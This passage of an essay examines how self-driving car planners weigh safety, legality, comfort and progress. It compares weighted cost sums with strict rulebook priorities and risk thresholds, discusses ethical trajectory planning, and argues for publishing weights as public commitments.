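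Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner minimised either the risk to its own car, the risk to others, or the average of the two, together with a term for travel efficiency. In 683 simulated scenarios, switching from the car's own risk to the average increased the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk cost for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Considering only others led to the highest overall risk, because the car's own risk rose so much. These percentages may not carry over to real streets, because the other vehicles did not react to the car and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other road users were about it. But the results do show that the choice of whose risk to count can make a substantial difference. Averaging the two risks is also a moral choice, which the researchers did not derive from anyone's driving.

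Common practice can also be a bad standard. If nearly everyone on a road drives at 80 where the limit is 65, a planner that learns their trade-offs accurately will break the law. Engineers already seem to accept this, because they select whose driving to learn from. Sadat and colleagues told their drivers to obey all traffic rules, and Huang and colleagues chose Waymo's vehicles as experts partly because they didn't drive aggressively. These choices assume that some driving is more worth copying than the rest, and engineers can't learn which driving that is from the recordings alone.

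### Finite weights and strict priorities

Even if everyone agreed on what matters, a weighted sum might be the wrong way to express it, because it lets enough of something else outweigh any harm. With the earlier weights of 4 on clearance and 0.5 on lost progress, the car will come half a metre inside the safe gap if doing so avoids losing more than 4 units of progress. Raising the clearance weight to 4,000 raises that threshold to 4,000 units, but no finite weight rules out the trade.

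Many people think that some things should not be traded off in this way, and that no amount of saved time justifies running somebody over. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes a method that Censi, Slutsky and colleagues used at the self-driving company nuTonomy to put such priorities into a car. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. For a collision with a person, the measure might be the energy transferred to the person's body. A rulebook then ranks the rules, and a lower rule matters only when two outcomes are tied on the higher ones. A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked against each other, or give several the same rank and combine them in a weighted sum.

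In one test, a car had to pass a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary and left a good gap. When the ranking was reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed too close. The order of the rules is enough to predict both results.

A second test shows that a strict order can also have unpleasant consequences. Two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, too close for it to stop. When the rulebook ranked all collisions equally, the car swerved towards the vehicle in the opposite lane, which gave it more distance to brake and so a slower impact. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. Because the order was strict, it would have done so however large the difference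 in speed.

In practice, a large finite weight can often have the same effect as a strict order of priorities, because a short plan can save only a limited amount of time. A planner that looks ten seconds ahead at 14 metres per second can lose at most 140 metres of progress. If progress is measured in metres, any clearance weight above 140 stops the planner from coming half a metre too close to save time.

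Whether the imitation is exact depends on the formula for the penalty. Suppose that each metre inside the safe gap reduces the car's other costs by 3 units. If the penalty is w times the shortfall, any weight above 3 makes the car keep the full gap. If the penalty is w times the square of the shortfall, total cost is lowest at a shortfall of 3/(2w) metres, which shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero. The shortfall is 15 centimetres for a weight of 10 and 1.5 centimetres for a weight of 100.

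*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a truck company's research planner. The proof covers convex problems, in which a blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Waiting behind a cyclist and passing can each be acceptable, but a blend of the two may nearly hit the cyclist, so the proof applies only once the vehicle has chosen a manoeuvre.

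They then calculated which weights would reproduce a strict ranking of safety above legal rules above comfort, using a rulebook of 25 rules. Engineers commonly weight the three levels in proportions such as 100:10:1, but the calculated weights were nearly equal in nine of the eleven types of scenario. Each weight only has to be large enough to stop the planner from breaking that rule to gain something less important, so even comfort may need a large weight to outrank progress. In scenarios that constrained the weights, comfort needed a weight of at least about 89, compared with 10 under the usual method.

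Someone comparing these nearly equal weights would conclude that the planner gave comfort the same priority as safety, although the weights were calculated to put safety first. No single set of weights stayed valid for a whole drive, and half of the sets stopped reproducing the ranking by the next moment the researchers checked. If people's values include strict priorities, a fixed list of weights is a poor way to record them.

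### Strict priorities under risk

The usual objection to strict priorities is that they can leave a car stuck. If keeping a safe gap ranks above avoiding delay, the car will follow a cyclist for ten kilometres rather than come one centimetre inside the gap. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a milder case, in which a simulated car stopped because its rule against changing lanes ranked above its rules on speed. Censi and colleagues avoid this in their example by ranking a rule against getting stuck above all others. But that rule also outranks clearance, so the car will squeeze past an obstacle if there is no other way through.

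Uncertainty makes the problem much worse. Almost every movement carries some chance of hitting somebody. If the car must minimise that chance before it considers anything else, a difference of one in a billion will outweigh an hour's delay, and the safest plan may be to stay parked. If the rule applies only to collisions that are certain to happen, it will almost never apply. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) argues that moral theories with strict priorities face this problem generally, and risk becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson) similarly finds that such priorities may produce paralysis or cyclical choices. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) replies that theories with strict priorities can still give satisfactory guidance.

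Wongpiromsarn, who also worked on the original rulebooks, deals with paralysis by adding a threshold. Each rule has a largest acceptable risk, and the planner counts only the excess:

excess risk = max(risk − threshold, 0)

Suppose the threshold for the risk of hitting a cyclist is 10 in a million. Waiting has no risk and passing has a risk of 9 in a million, so neither exceeds the threshold. The car therefore passes, following the lower-ranked rule about delay. If the risk of passing rises to 11 in a million, it exceeds the threshold by 1 in a million, and the car waits, however long the delay. Wongpiromsarn explains that the threshold prevents the planner from optimising the top rules so hard that the lower ones never matter.

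A risk threshold gets the car moving, but it treats a risk of 9 in a million as no worse than zero, even if the car gains only a second by taking it. A weighted sum would count the difference. The threshold also has to apply to a particular unit, such as one pass or one day. Twenty passes at 9 in a million each add up to a risk of about 180 in a million, so a car may satisfy the threshold on every pass and far exceed it over a day. Somebody still has to decide how much danger is acceptable for the sake of getting around, and the threshold makes that decision explicit.

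### Weights chosen on ethical grounds

Some researchers have made such decisions openly instead of learning them from drivers. Gerdes and Thornton explain that in control engineering, the designer chooses goals and the controller finds the steering, braking and throttle inputs that achieve them. A designer can express a duty as a constraint that plans must not break, and a concern about consequences as a weighted cost. *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (Thornton, Pan and colleagues, 2017) is an early example of this approach to ethics. In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), Thornton designed a speed controller for situations where a pedestrian may be about to cross, revised it with a method that starts from the values at stake, and tested it in a real car on a closed course.

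Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built the most explicit version. For every candidate trajectory, their planner estimates the risk to each road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and comes from US crash data, with separate formulas for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The model deliberately ignores age and gender. The planner first sets aside any trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless nothing better is available. It then adds up costs for risk, comfort and mobility. The risk cost combines four principles:

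- Keep the average risk across all road users low.
- Keep the differences in risk between road users small.
- Keep the worst possible harm low, however unlikely it is.
- Count the risk to people less if they are responsible for creating it.

The first two principles, minimizing average risk and equalizing risk, can conflict. Suppose one trajectory gives the car's passenger a risk of 1 and a cyclist a risk of 5, while another gives each of them a risk of 4 (these numbers are invented). The first has a lower average risk (3 against 4) but a larger difference between the two people (4 against 0). With equal weights on the two principles, the first trajectory costs 7 and the second costs 4, so the car picks the second, even though its total risk is higher. The car would pick the first if the weight on equality were less than a quarter of the weight on the average.

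Geisslinger and colleagues weighted all the principles equally in their simulations, as an example rather than a recommendation. But equal weights are not neutral. The third principle does not multiply harm by a probability, so its values can be thousands of times larger than ordinary risks. The designers reduce these values by raising harm to a power γ. A harm of 0.3 stays at 0.3 if γ is 1 but becomes about 0.000006 if γ is 10. The choice of γ may therefore affect the car's behaviour more than the published weights do.

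Geisslinger and colleagues compared the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios with a selfish one that considered only its own car's risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, pedestrians, cyclists and other third parties faced clearly lower risks with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the risks to the car itself were similar. The harm in simulated accidents mostly followed the same pattern, but for third parties as a whole it was about the same with these two planners. They attribute this partly to the small number of accidents. They couldn't test the responsibility principle because the simulated traffic followed fixed paths.

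Tolksdorf and colleagues object that this planner estimates risk only from the car's perspective. They also cite a published criticism that it takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles may conflict in some situations. The potential conflict seems less damaging to me than it sounds, because principles often conflict and a planner that shows how it balances them gives critics something specific to dispute.

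### A weight as a public commitment

Learned weights are poor evidence of what people value, but a weight can still express a commitment about how a machine will trade off one goal against another. For example, a company might announce that its cars will wait up to thirty seconds behind a cyclist to avoid passing ten centimetres inside the safe gap. This commitment doesn't depend on any theory of how drivers think. A regulator can test whether the cars keep to it, and cyclists can argue that thirty seconds is too short.

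For this, the company would have to go beyond a list of weights and state its exchange rates in units that people understand, along with the definition of the safe gap and any thresholds. If it promised a strict priority, it should publish and test the order itself, since Hajieghrary and colleagues found that fixed weights may stop reproducing an order within moments. Wongpiromsarn proves that, under a rulebook, any trajectory that does better than the chosen one on some rule must do worse on another rule that isn't lower in priority. The company could therefore always name a rule on which the alternative would have done worse. This explanation would be accurate only for the risks that the car had estimated, so it would leave out a cyclist whom the sensors missed.

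Recordings of human driving could still suggest a starting point. If drivers typically wait twenty seconds, a company might adopt twenty, or decide that cyclists deserve more. Either way, the number's authority would come from the people who adopted it, and they could be asked to defend it. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make the most important of these choices, and that national or global regulations should set priorities for safety and liability after an informed public debate. They estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. A public debate could settle the order of the groups, though not every detail of the list. Geisslinger and colleagues likewise want all road users to have a say in the weights and the maximum acceptable risk, which would include the cyclists and pedestrians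 who never supplied any training data.
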